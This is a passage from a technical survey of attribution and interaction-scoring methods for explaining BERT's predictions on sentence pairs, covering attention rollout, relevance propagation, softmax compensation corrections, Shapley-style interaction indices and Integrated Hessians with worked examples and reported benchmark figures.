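Part of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from BERT's architecture. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods with leave-one-out on BERT-base fine-tuned on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Integrated gradients scores had an average correlation of −0.05 with leave-one-out scores, so the two were practically unrelated. Attention, depth and normalisation each distort scores in a different way, and researchers have designed methods for transformers that correct particular distortions. Many tests of these methods used single texts, so they provide limited evidence about sentence pairs.

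### Words mix from layer to layer

After the first layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing on 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, using pre-trained BERT-base without fine-tuning. They computed the gradient of the vector at each position and layer with respect to every input token. They then divided each gradient's length by the sum of the lengths for that vector to get each token's share in it.

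The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. In the last two layers, however, some other token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

Brunner and colleagues also found that a linear function could identify 93% of the tokens from their last-layer vectors when the candidates were limited to tokens from the same input. The two results are compatible because a vector can contain enough information about "banjo" to identify it even when most of the vector's content comes from other tokens.

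In the example pair, a high score for the position of "banjo" in the tenth layer may therefore reflect information from "guitar", which could have entered that position in any of the nine layers below. Likewise, an attention weight in an upper layer connects two positions that each mix information from several words. This problem affects any method that takes its scores from upper layers, but not the methods in the previous section, which score input tokens. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they are based on gradients and fine-tuning may change them.

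### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights from the CLS position are available after every forward pass and can be plotted as a heat map, but they don't fully explain a prediction. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so what it adds to a position depends on both. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. The weights also don't cover the residual connection or the feed-forward network.

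In long inputs, different attention weights can produce the same head output. Each value vector in BERT-base has 64 numbers, so a head's output at one position gives 64 equations for the weights. An input of 100 tokens has 100 unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved that this remains true when the weights must be positive and sum to 1, provided that the input has more than 65 tokens. The running pair has only 15 tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to it, but a pair with a long MNLI premise can have more than 65.

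They also computed "effective attention", the weights that remain after subtracting the part that has no effect on the output. Earlier work had found that SEP tokens receive a lot of attention in BERT's middle layers, but this peak disappears in the effective weights. A heat map of raw attention could therefore mark a separator as important even though the attention it received made no difference to the output.

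The proof bears on a dispute between two 2019 papers, *Attention is not Explanation* by Jain and Wallace and *Attention is not not Explanation* by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Both concerned LSTMs with a single layer of attention. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a text word by word. According to Brunner and colleagues, Jain and Wallace constructed different attention weights that left the model's decisions unchanged. They also found that the original weights correlated only weakly to moderately with gradient-based scores. They argued that if different weights lead to the same decision, the original weights can't be the unique reason for it.

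Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that such alternatives are easy to find, but the alternative weights performed worse than the learned ones on a simple diagnostic task. They argued that the learned weights contain information the alternatives lack, and that the existence of alternatives does not make the learned weights meaningless.

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights determine the decision, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether they carry information about the task. Weights can carry that information and still rank the words wrongly, so Jain and Wallace's standard is the relevant one for a heat map. The case for reading any one table of weights as an explanation is also weaker for BERT than for the LSTMs, because BERT has 144 of them.

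### Softmax compensates for what is removed

Attention weights from one position always add up to 1, so removing a token increases the weights of the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate the consequence with three tokens. The first two have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1 each, and the third has a weight and a value of 0. The head's output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one removes the first token, the whole weight moves to the second and the output is still 1. Removing only the second token also changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore gives both tokens a score of zero, although removing them together lowers the output to 0. (Shapley values would give each of them 0.5.)

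Gradients have the same blind spot. Let *a*ⱼ be the raw attention score of token *j* before the softmax, *s*ⱼ its weight after the softmax, and *g*ⱼ the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. Then

∂*f* / ∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σₖ *s*ₖ (*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

If all the tokens with substantial weights contribute equally to the logit, the differences in the brackets are zero for those tokens and the gradient almost vanishes. This happens because increasing *a*ⱼ raises the weight of token *j* but lowers the total weight of the other tokens by the same amount.

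Leave-one-out failed in the same way on the pair with two separate conflicts, but compensation can cause the failure inside a single attention head. Sentence pairs may be especially prone to compensation because they repeat words. "Man" occurs in both sentences of the running pair, and if a head at the CLS position draws similar information from both occurrences, masking one hardly changes that head's output.

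Edin and colleagues found cases of compensation in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They searched among the most influential 1% of attention weights for groups of tokens with nearly equal effects. They tested Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models, which are larger than BERT and generate text, so how often compensation occurs in BERT is an open question. The mechanism follows from the softmax function, which BERT also uses.

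### Layer normalisation cancels gradient times input

If all 768 numbers in a vector double, the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides them doubles too, and the result stays the same. Any output *f* that depends on a vector *x* only through its normalised version therefore ignores the scale of *x*. Two lines show what this does to gradient times input:

*f*(*c* · *x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *c* > 0

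Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · ∂*f* / ∂*x*ⱼ = 0

The second line is the derivative of the first with respect to *c*, at *c* = 1. Its left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so these scores add up to zero whatever the model predicts.

Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid division by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that the sum of the scores before normalisation is then ε / (ε + variance) times the sum after it. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one trillionth, the sum before normalisation is about a trillionth of the sum after it.

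BERT also normalises the sum of the word-piece, position and segment vectors before the first layer, so gradient times input computed on that sum gives every token a score of practically zero. Integrated gradients with a zero vector as the reference input has the same problem. All the intermediate inputs are scaled-down copies of the real one, so the model gives the same logits for all of them, and even 50 steps produce only zeros. The completeness check would reveal the error, because the gap would equal the whole difference to be explained. Using mask tokens as the reference input, or computing the gradients after the first normalisation, avoids this.

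Normalisation also compensates for missing contributions. When one contribution to a vector is removed, the standard deviation usually falls, and dividing by the smaller number enlarges the remaining contributions. In that case, a method that measures a component's effect by removing it underestimates the effect, much as it does with softmax.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, deals with mixing by following attention down to the input. It averages the heads in each layer into one table *A* and multiplies the tables:

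*Ã*⁽ˡ⁾ = *A*⁽ˡ⁾ · *Ã*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

The calculation starts from a table that gives each token a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other token. To account for residual connections, the usual version also adds this table to each layer's attention table and rescales the result.

An invented two-layer example shows the effect of the multiplication. Suppose that in the second layer, the CLS position puts a weight of 0.8 on the "banjo" position and 0.2 on the "guitar" position. In the first layer, the "banjo" position took half of its content from "guitar", the "guitar" position took a tenth of its content from "banjo", and each took the rest from itself. Rollout gives "banjo" 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 and "guitar" 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. "Guitar" now ranks above "banjo", the reverse of their order in the second layer's weights.

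Rollout does not use the value vectors or the feed-forward networks, so it inherits most of the omissions of the attention weights. It also doesn't use the classifier's matrix, so it cannot distinguish between labels. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared the word rankings that each method gave for two different classes. For rollout and raw attention, the rank correlation was 1.00 on all four datasets. In NLI, rollout would give the same heat map for entailment, neutral and contradiction, so it can't show why the model chose one label over another.

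Rollout also performed poorly in the available tests. Ali and colleagues started from an empty text, added words in order of importance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, random order scored 0.664, last-layer attention 0.712, rollout 0.713 and plain gradient times input 0.847. Gradient times input did much better than rollout despite its normalisation problem. Its scores can still rank words usefully even though their total is meaningless.

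### Vector norms and whole-layer decomposition

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis to account for the vector sizes that attention weights omit. It measures the length of the weighted value vector, α(*i*, *j*) *v*ⱼ, after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the token with weight 0.1 would correctly rank as the larger contributor.

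The same idea can cover a whole layer. The vector at each position is a sum, so one can record how much of it comes from each input token. Attention adds the tokens' parts in proportion to its weights, the residual connection adds the parts that were already there, and layer normalisation divides them all by the same number. Only the activation function in the feed-forward network can't be split exactly by token, because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results, so the method has to approximate. GlobEnc (2022) extended the analysis of single attention layers to the whole encoder layer and combined the results across layers.

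Lengths are also limited because they are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word raises or lowers a logit. If "guitar" contributes the vector (3, 0) and "man" contributes (−3, 0), both have a length of 3. But if the contradiction logit is the first number, "guitar" raises it by 3 and "man" lowers it by 3. A heat map of lengths would show the two words as equally important, with no sign that their effects are opposite.

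Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) removed the need for vector lengths in *DecompX*. Their method keeps the parts of each representation that come from different tokens separate through all the layers, then passes them through the classifier. This gives each token a signed contribution to each label's logit, so its effects on different labels can be compared, which rollout does not allow. They reported that DecompX consistently outperformed earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests on several datasets.

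Such a decomposition treats the attention weights as fixed. It shows what a head copied from "guitar" to the position of "banjo", but not the match between query and key that made the head attend to "guitar". Relevance propagation can also treat the weights as fixed or account for how they were computed, and researchers have compared both approaches.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a logit downwards from the top of the model. At each layer, it divides each number's relevance among the numbers below in proportion to what they contributed to it. If an output of 4 consists of 3 from one input and 1 from another, and its relevance is 2, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation and amounts to completeness at every step. Like gradient times input, LRP needs only one forward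 and one backward pass.

Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input is a form of LRP, and that it breaks conservation in attention heads and layer normalisation. They proposed treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations are then linear, so the ordinary rule applies. In code, this only requires blocking the gradient at these two points and computing gradient times input as usual.

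The constant divisor accounts for most of the improvement. In the SST-2 test where plain gradient times input scored 0.847, holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, holding only the divisor constant gave 0.907, and holding both constant gave 0.908. The combination also scored highest on the other eight datasets, which contained film reviews, tweets, conversational utterances, images and molecules, but no sentence pairs.

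Treating attention weights as constants is riskier for sentence pairs than for film reviews, because the comparison between two sentences may consist partly of matches between queries and keys. Suppose a head at the position of "banjo" attends to "guitar" because the query at "banjo" matches the key at "guitar". The rule assigns relevance to the content copied from "guitar" and none to the match. "Banjo" can still receive relevance through the residual connection and other heads, but not for its role in selecting "guitar".

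*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended propagation to the attention weights. Its rule gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax with a linear approximation and splits it equally between queries and keys. The halving prevents double counting. In a numerical example by Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Gradient times input counts the effect once through the query and once through the key, which gives 360, and halving restores 180. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported that it was more faithful than existing methods.

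You et al. compared both rules on BERT-base, using sentences from SST and longer film reviews from IMDB. Their removal test compares the effects of removing the lowest-ranked words first and removing the highest-ranked words first, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
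| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You et al. used leave-one-out as the standard and concluded that propagating relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, especially in the middle and later layers. The removal test supports this less clearly, with AttnLRP slightly ahead on SST and slightly behind on IMDB. Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard because it gives low scores to words whose removal the softmax compensates for. On IMDB, both relevance methods scored about twice as high as leave-one-out in the removal test. A low correlation with leave-one-out may therefore partly reflect leave-one-out's own errors.

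Their second objection to AttnLRP, which does not depend on that standard, is that the method can give different scores to two models that compute the same function. In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if the program first multiplies 2 by 3, halving the relevance at each step gives the three factors 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 between two networks that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. BERT has a softmax between the two multiplications, so their order cannot simply be swapped, and it is unknown how much the problem affects BERT in practice.

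LRP implementations also differ in how they treat the feed-forward networks. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, applied special rules only in the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance properly through the feed-forward activation function. The usual fix is to pass relevance through that function unchanged. A report that says only "LRP" therefore does not specify which rules the researcher used for attention, normalisation and activation.

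### Relevance propagation on two texts

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, tested the conservation rules on sentence pairs in Siamese encoders. They fine-tuned BERT-base to count the nouns two sentences shared, so they knew which word pairs should matter. They scored every pair of words across the two sentences with a version of LRP and its counterpart that uses ordinary derivatives.

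The average similarity to the correct pattern was 0.81 with the conservation rules and 0.62 with ordinary derivatives. Comparing the words' vectors, with no attribution method, gave 0.67 and so did better than the ordinary derivatives. Vasileiou and Eberle also added words to real sentence pairs in order of importance and measured how quickly the sentence vector approached its original value. The LRP version did best on this test too.

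This is good evidence that the rules help with pairs in a Siamese encoder. It does not show whether constant attention weights do harm in a joint encoder, because no head in a Siamese encoder connects the two sentences.

Edin and colleagues' evidence comes from models that read both texts together, but these models generate text and are not versions of BERT. Three of the six datasets have two texts: FEVER and SciFact, where the model checks a claim against evidence, and BoolQ, where it answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. Of the three, I expect FEVER's comparison of claim and evidence to resemble NLI most closely.

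One study measured how much the prediction changes when the highest-ranked words are removed. Averaged over five LLaMA and Qwen models on FEVER, AttnLRP scored 0.66, plain gradient times input 0.46 and integrated gradients 0.37. Relevance propagation that includes the attention weights therefore works well on at least one task that requires comparing two texts.

### Correcting gradients for softmax compensation

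Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Ali and colleagues did, and halves the gradients of products, as AttnLRP does. The third change is new and corrects for compensation. In the backward pass only, GIM divides the raw attention scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax, which makes the attention weights more even.

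Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The two useful tokens share about 99% of the weight, and the gradient for each of their scores is only about 0.0045. With the temperature of 2, the third token's weight rises from about 1% to 6%. Lowering a useful token's score now shifts more of its weight to the useless token, so the gradient more than triples to about 0.015. The correction approximates the effect of removing both useful tokens together.

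On FEVER, GIM averaged 0.65 over the same five models, about the same as AttnLRP. Edin and colleagues also switched off one part of GIM at a time. The table gives average scores over five Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models on the datasets with two texts. Higher scores are better.

| Version of GIM | BoolQ | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
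| Without the constant divisor | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Without halving | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The softmax correction hardly changed these averages, while the two older corrections changed them substantially. On a second measure, which keeps only the highest-ranked words, the softmax correction helped on BoolQ but not on FEVER or SciFact. Compensation therefore does affect individual attention scores, but correcting for it this way did little to improve the ranking of words. Edin and colleagues call the correction a naive solution because it assumes that a change in the input always affects all the competing attention scores at once. For BERT, the constant divisor is the first correction to make.

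### Contrast-CAT

Han and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that a model's internal vectors contain much that has nothing to do with the label being explained. Their method, Contrast-CAT, subtracts the vectors of a reference text to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for that label. For token *i* and label *c*, the score is

score(*i*) = Σₗ *α̂*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ Σⱼ (∂*f*_c / ∂*A*ᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾) · (*A*ᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ − *R*ᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾)

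where *A* stands for the vectors of the text, *R* for those of the reference text, and *α̂* for the average attention to the token in layer *l*. The method repeats the calculation with 30 reference texts. It then tests each resulting heat map by removing the top words, keeps the maps that lower the probability most, and averages them.

In a removal test on SST-2 with BERT-base, Contrast-CAT scored 0.654, compared with 0.463 for the next best method and 0.329 for rollout. Its score depended heavily on the choice of reference texts, falling to 0.433 with random references and to 0.089 with references from the same class as the text.

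Part of this lead may come from the selection step, because Contrast-CAT chooses its heat maps with one word-removal test and Han and colleagues evaluated them with another. A fairer comparison would let the other methods choose among several maps in the same way. Contrast-CAT also attributes each upper-layer vector to the word at the same position, so it is affected by attention mixing information across positions.

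Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT only on single texts, mainly product, restaurant and film reviews. To apply it to sentence pairs, a researcher would have to decide how to choose references, because the formula subtracts vectors position by position. "Banjo" is the fourteenth token of the running pair, but in a reference pair with a longer premise, the fourteenth token could belong to the premise. SNLI's writers produced three hypotheses for each premise, so one possible solution is to take the reference from a pair with the same premise and a different label. The premise words would then stay aligned, and only the hypothesis would vary.

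## Scoring relations between words of the two sentences

Better propagation rules still return one score per word, so they cannot show whether BERT compared "guitar" with "banjo" or used each word separately. Distinguishing these cases requires a score for the pair of words. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which can differ widely for the same prediction because they are based on different definitions of interaction.

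### The interaction of two words

The interaction of words *i* and *j* is, as before, *f*(both) − *f*(*i* only) − *f*(*j* only) + *f*(neither). In the invented example, the contradiction logit is 4 with both instrument words, 1 with only one of them and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The other 2 comes from the words' separate effects, which are 1 each.

The formula also separates this model from the two that single-word scores could not distinguish from it. The interaction is 0 for both of those models, whose logits are 4, 2, 2 and 0 in one and 4, 1, 1 and −2 in the other.

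An interaction can be negative even when both words support the label, because their evidence overlaps. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant with a low income and high debts. Fixing either problem alone might not change the rejection, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, the hypothesis "A woman is playing a banjo" conflicts with the premise twice. If either "woman" or "banjo" alone raises the logit from 0 to 4, and both together also give 4, their interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4.

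The choice between logits and probabilities matters more here than for single words. In the model where each instrument word adds 2 to the contradiction logit and the other two logits stay at 0 and 1, the probability of contradiction is 0.936 with both words, 0.665 with one and 0.212 with neither. This gives an interaction of −0.18, which comes entirely from the softmax, because the model only adds the two words' effects on the logit. Logits or log-odds are therefore safer for scoring pairs.

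### Averaging over contexts

The interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. Suppose the logit rises by 2 only if "guitar", "banjo" and the hypothesis word "playing" are all present. The interaction between the two instrument words is then 2 when "playing" is present and 0 when it is absent. A single score has to average the interaction over contexts, meaning sets of other words, and the main indices weight these contexts differently.

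The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs. If *m*ᵢⱼ(*T*) is the interaction of words *i* and *j* when the words in *T* are also present, and *d* is the number of words, the index is

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Σ |*T*|! (*d* − |*T*| − 2)! / (*d* − 1)! · *m*ᵢⱼ(*T*)

where the sum runs over all sets *T* of other words. Every context size gets the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index instead gives every set the same weight, 1/2^(*d*−2). Both indices are 1 in the example with "playing", but they can diverge in longer inputs. With 30 words, the context without any other words has a weight of 1/29 in the Shapley index and about 1 in 268 million in the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index therefore depends almost entirely on inputs with roughly half of the words missing, which are far from anything BERT saw in fine-tuning.

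Patel and colleagues nevertheless favour the Banzhaf index and prove that it is the only index that satisfies four conditions they consider natural. One of these conditions is useful for BERT, which splits some words into pieces. If "banjo" is split into two pieces, its interaction with "guitar" equals the sum of the two pieces' interactions with "guitar". Shapley-based scores do not generally have this property.

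The Shapley interaction index gives scores for words and pairs that do not add up to the output, which *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls a critical drawback. In the 4/1/1/0 example, the two words have Shapley values of 2 each and their interaction is 2, for a total of 6 instead of 4. Dhamdhere, Agarwal and Sundararajan designed the Shapley-Taylor index to remove this discrepancy in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). It gives each word only the effect that word has by itself and divides the rest among the pairs, so the scores in the example add up correctly, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

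To compute the index for a pair, one arranges all the words in a random order, measures the interaction in the context of the words that precede both members of the pair, and averages over all orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the result as a formula, which for pairs is

*I*(*i*, *j*) = (2/*d*) Σ *m*ᵢⱼ(*T*) / C(*d* − 1, |*T*|)

In the example with "playing", each of the three pairs gets 2/3 and the single words get nothing, so the total is correct. Part of an effect that requires three words thus appears as three pair effects. The index also gives more weight to contexts with few other words. With 30 words, the context without any other words has a weight of 1/15, while the context with all of them, which is closest to the real input, has a weight of 1/435.

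### Bivariate Shapley

The indices above give the same score to "guitar" with "banjo" as to "banjo" with "guitar". Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, argued that this hides one-sided dependence. Their bivariate Shapley score measures the influence of word *i* when word *j* is present:

*E*(*i* given *j*) = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

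The terms are the same as for an ordinary Shapley value, but the sum includes only sets *S* that contain *j*. The 4/1/1/0 example has only one such set, so each word gets ½ · (4 − 1) = 1.5 given the other.

The scores in the two directions differ if the model has a shortcut. Suppose "banjo" alone gives a logit of 4, "guitar" alone gives 1, and both together give 4. The score for "guitar" given "banjo" is ½ · (4 − 4) = 0, while the score for "banjo" given "guitar" is ½ · (4 − 1) = 1.5. "Banjo" makes "guitar" redundant, but "guitar" doesn't make "banjo" redundant. The symmetric formula gives −1, which shows that the words' effects overlap but not which word is redundant.

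Masoomi and colleagues draw the scores as a graph with arrows between words. In their example, a recurrent network classified the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. Based on ordinary Shapley values, "surprisingly" appeared to be a strong positive influence. The graph had no arrow from "worst" to "surprisingly", so "surprisingly" had no influence once "worst" was present. It also had no arrows in either direction between "worst" and "awful", so each made the other redundant.

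However, an arrow does not prove that two words interact. In the model that adds 2 for each instrument word, each word's score given the other is ½ · (4 − 2) = 1, although the words do not interact. For sentence pairs, missing arrows are more informative than existing ones. Masoomi and colleagues evaluated the method on images, film reviews, survey data and gene data, but not on sentence pairs.

### Archipelago

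*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a framework with separate components for detecting which words interact and measuring how much they contribute together. Other methods use one number for both.

ArchDetect finds the interactions by applying the four-term formula in only two contexts, one with all other words present and one with all other words replaced by the reference input. It squares the two results and averages them. In the example with "playing", the interaction of the instrument words is 2 in the full context and 0 in the empty one, so the strength is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Squaring prevents positive and negative interactions from cancelling, but it discards the sign.

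The two contexts are enough only if no interaction of more than three words requires some words to be present and others absent. Tsang and colleagues consider such interactions unlikely because the placeholder for an absent word has no meaning. On a sentiment dataset, the strongest interactions found in BERT changed little when they added a third context, which supports the assumption for single sentences. The assumption is less certain for sentence pairs, where removing a word from one sentence can affect how the two match.

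ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs. If "guitar" interacts with "banjo" and "banjo" with "playing", all three words form one set. The second component, ArchAttribute, gives each set *I* the score

*φ*(*I*) = *f*(only the words in *I*) − *f*(reference input)

In the original example, "guitar" and "banjo" together score 4 − 0 = 4, which includes their two separate effects and the interaction of 2.

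Tsang and colleagues prefer this total because an interaction is hard to read as evidence for or against a label. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" both lower the sentiment score, but each lowers it less when the other is present. Their interaction is therefore positive, but ArchAttribute gives the pair a negative score, as a reader would expect.

In a test on BERT, Tsang and colleagues compared each method's scores for phrases with human ratings of the same phrases' sentiment. Among the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores, the correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. People rated the total sentiment of a phrase, which is close to what ArchAttribute measures and quite different from an interaction, so these figures do not show that ArchAttribute is better at finding interactions. Because the test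 compares scores with human judgments, it also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

### What pair scores cost

If each sentence has 15 words, there are 225 word pairs that cross between the sentences. Applying the four-term formula to each pair separately would take 900 model calls, but most of these calls would repeat an input. With all other words present, only 256 calls are needed: one for the full input, 30 for inputs with one word missing and 225 for inputs with two words missing.

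| Scores for a 15 + 15 word input | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Cross-sentence pairs, one context | 256 |
| Cross-sentence pairs, both ArchDetect contexts | 512 |
| All 435 pairs, both ArchDetect contexts | 932 |
| Cross-sentence pairs, 200 sampled contexts per pair | up to 180,000 |
| Exact Shapley or Banzhaf interaction indices | 1,073,741,824 |

The methods in the first three rows are feasible for BERT and require about as much computation as KernelSHAP. Computing the exact indices is infeasible for the same reason as computing exact Shapley values.

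Newer methods reduce the number of model calls by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX, published in 2025, runs the model on a set of masked inputs and uses signal processing techniques to recover the large interactions from the outputs. The number of calls depends mainly on how many interactions are large, and it grows slowly with the length of the text. For short pairs like those in SNLI, the direct calculation requires few enough model calls to be practical. The newer methods save more calls when premises are long or when interactions involve three or more words. A 30-word input has 4,060 possible three-word interactions.

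### Integrated Hessians

If the model's gradients are available, pair scores can be computed from derivatives instead of by removing words. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) applies integrated gradients twice. A word's integrated gradients score is a function of the whole input, so the score for "guitar" changes when "banjo" changes. The second application measures how much "banjo" contributed to the score for "guitar".

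With a reference input of zero and *f*ᵢ for the derivative of *f* with respect to *x*ᵢ, the ordinary score is

*φ*ᵢ(*x*) = *x*ᵢ ∫ *f*ᵢ(α*x*) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1. Its derivative with respect to another input *x*ⱼ is

∂*φ*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ = *x*ᵢ ∫ α *f*ᵢⱼ(α*x*) dα

The factor α appears because *x*ⱼ enters *f* only after multiplication by α. Averaging this derivative along a second path, with β running from 0 to 1, and multiplying by *x*ⱼ gives the pair score:

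Γᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ ∫∫ αβ *f*ᵢⱼ(αβ*x*) dα dβ

The second derivatives *f*ᵢⱼ form a table called the Hessian, which gives the method its name. When *i* and *j* are the same input, differentiating *φ*ᵢ adds the term *x*ᵢ ∫∫ *f*ᵢ(αβ*x*) dα dβ. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the effect of input *i* after subtracting its interactions. The scores Γᵢⱼ together satisfy completeness.

The simplest test case is *f* = *xy* at the point (1, 1), with the reference input (0, 0). The second derivative *f*ₓᵧ is 1 everywhere, so the pair score is ∫∫ αβ dα dβ = 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. On the diagonal, the derivative with respect to *x* is *y*, which equals αβ at the intermediate points, so the score is again 1/4. All four entries are 1/4, and they sum to the output, 1.

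Integrated Hessians thus counts half of the output as separate effects, although neither input has an effect on its own, since the product is zero if either input is zero. The four-term formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and assigns the entire output to the interaction. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Integrated Hessians measures how the credit for each input changes as both inputs grow together from zero, while the four-term formula compares only the outputs at the four end points.

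The table applies the definitions to three invented models. The numbers in brackets are the logits with both words, with each word alone, and with neither. For Integrated Hessians, the models are *a* + *b* + 2*ab*, 2*a* + 2*b* and 4*a* + 4*b* − 4*ab*. With only two words, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Shapley-Taylor interaction indices all equal the four-term formula.

| Score | Model compares the words (4, 1, 1, 0) | Model adds them (4, 2, 2, 0) | Either word suffices (4, 4, 4, 0) |
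|---|---|---|---|
| Four-term formula | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Bivariate Shapley, either direction | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| ArchDetect, strength | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| ArchAttribute | 4 for the pair | 2 for each word | 4 for the pair |
| Integrated Hessians, pair entry | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Two methods can therefore rank the word pairs of one prediction differently without either misrepresenting the model. Janizek and colleagues made this point about Archipelago, whose scores measure the total contribution of a group of words rather than the quantity they wanted to measure. A score that tests whether BERT compares "guitar" with "banjo" must be zero for a model that merely adds the words' separate contributions. Bivariate Shapley does not meet this requirement, and neither does the ArchAttribute formula when applied to a pair that ArchDetect has not selected.

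Integrated Hessians requires a smooth model. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which consists of two straight lines and so has a second derivative of zero. For these networks, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the explanation. BERT's activation function, GELU, is already smooth. In Janizek and colleagues' experiments, 50 intermediate points were often enough, and fewer than 300 always sufficed. For a 15-word premise and a 15-word hypothesis, scoring one premise word against all the hypothesis words takes one second-order backward pass at each intermediate point, so 50 points require 750 passes for the whole premise.

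In simulated data with 10 inputs and 20 known interactions, the method identified the important interactions better than ArchDetect and the other heuristic methods, and about as well as the two Shapley-based indices. The language experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews. For "this movie was not bad", the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT. In a simpler network that wrongly classified the sentence as negative, it found mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". It is reasonable to expect the method to be useful for sentence pairs, but this still needs testing because Janizek and colleagues did not report results for NLI or paraphrase identification.

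### Self-attention attribution

BERT's attention weights connect pairs of positions, so another approach is to measure how much each weight contributes to the prediction. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) does this by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the word vectors. Of the methods in this section that explain a joint encoder, this one has the most evidence from sentence pairs.

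For one layer, let *A* be the attention tables of all 12 heads, *A*ₕ the table of head *h*, and *F* the model's output as a function of these tables. The attribution of head *h* is

Attr(*A*ₕ) = *A*ₕ ⊙ ∫ ∂*F*(α*A*)/∂*A*ₕ dα

where α runs from 0 to 1 and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. At α = 0, no position in the layer receives anything through attention. The weights then grow in proportion until they reach their real values at α = 1. A connection scores highly if it has a substantial weight and the output is sensitive to it along the way. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, which took about one second for 128 tokens on a V100 graphics card.

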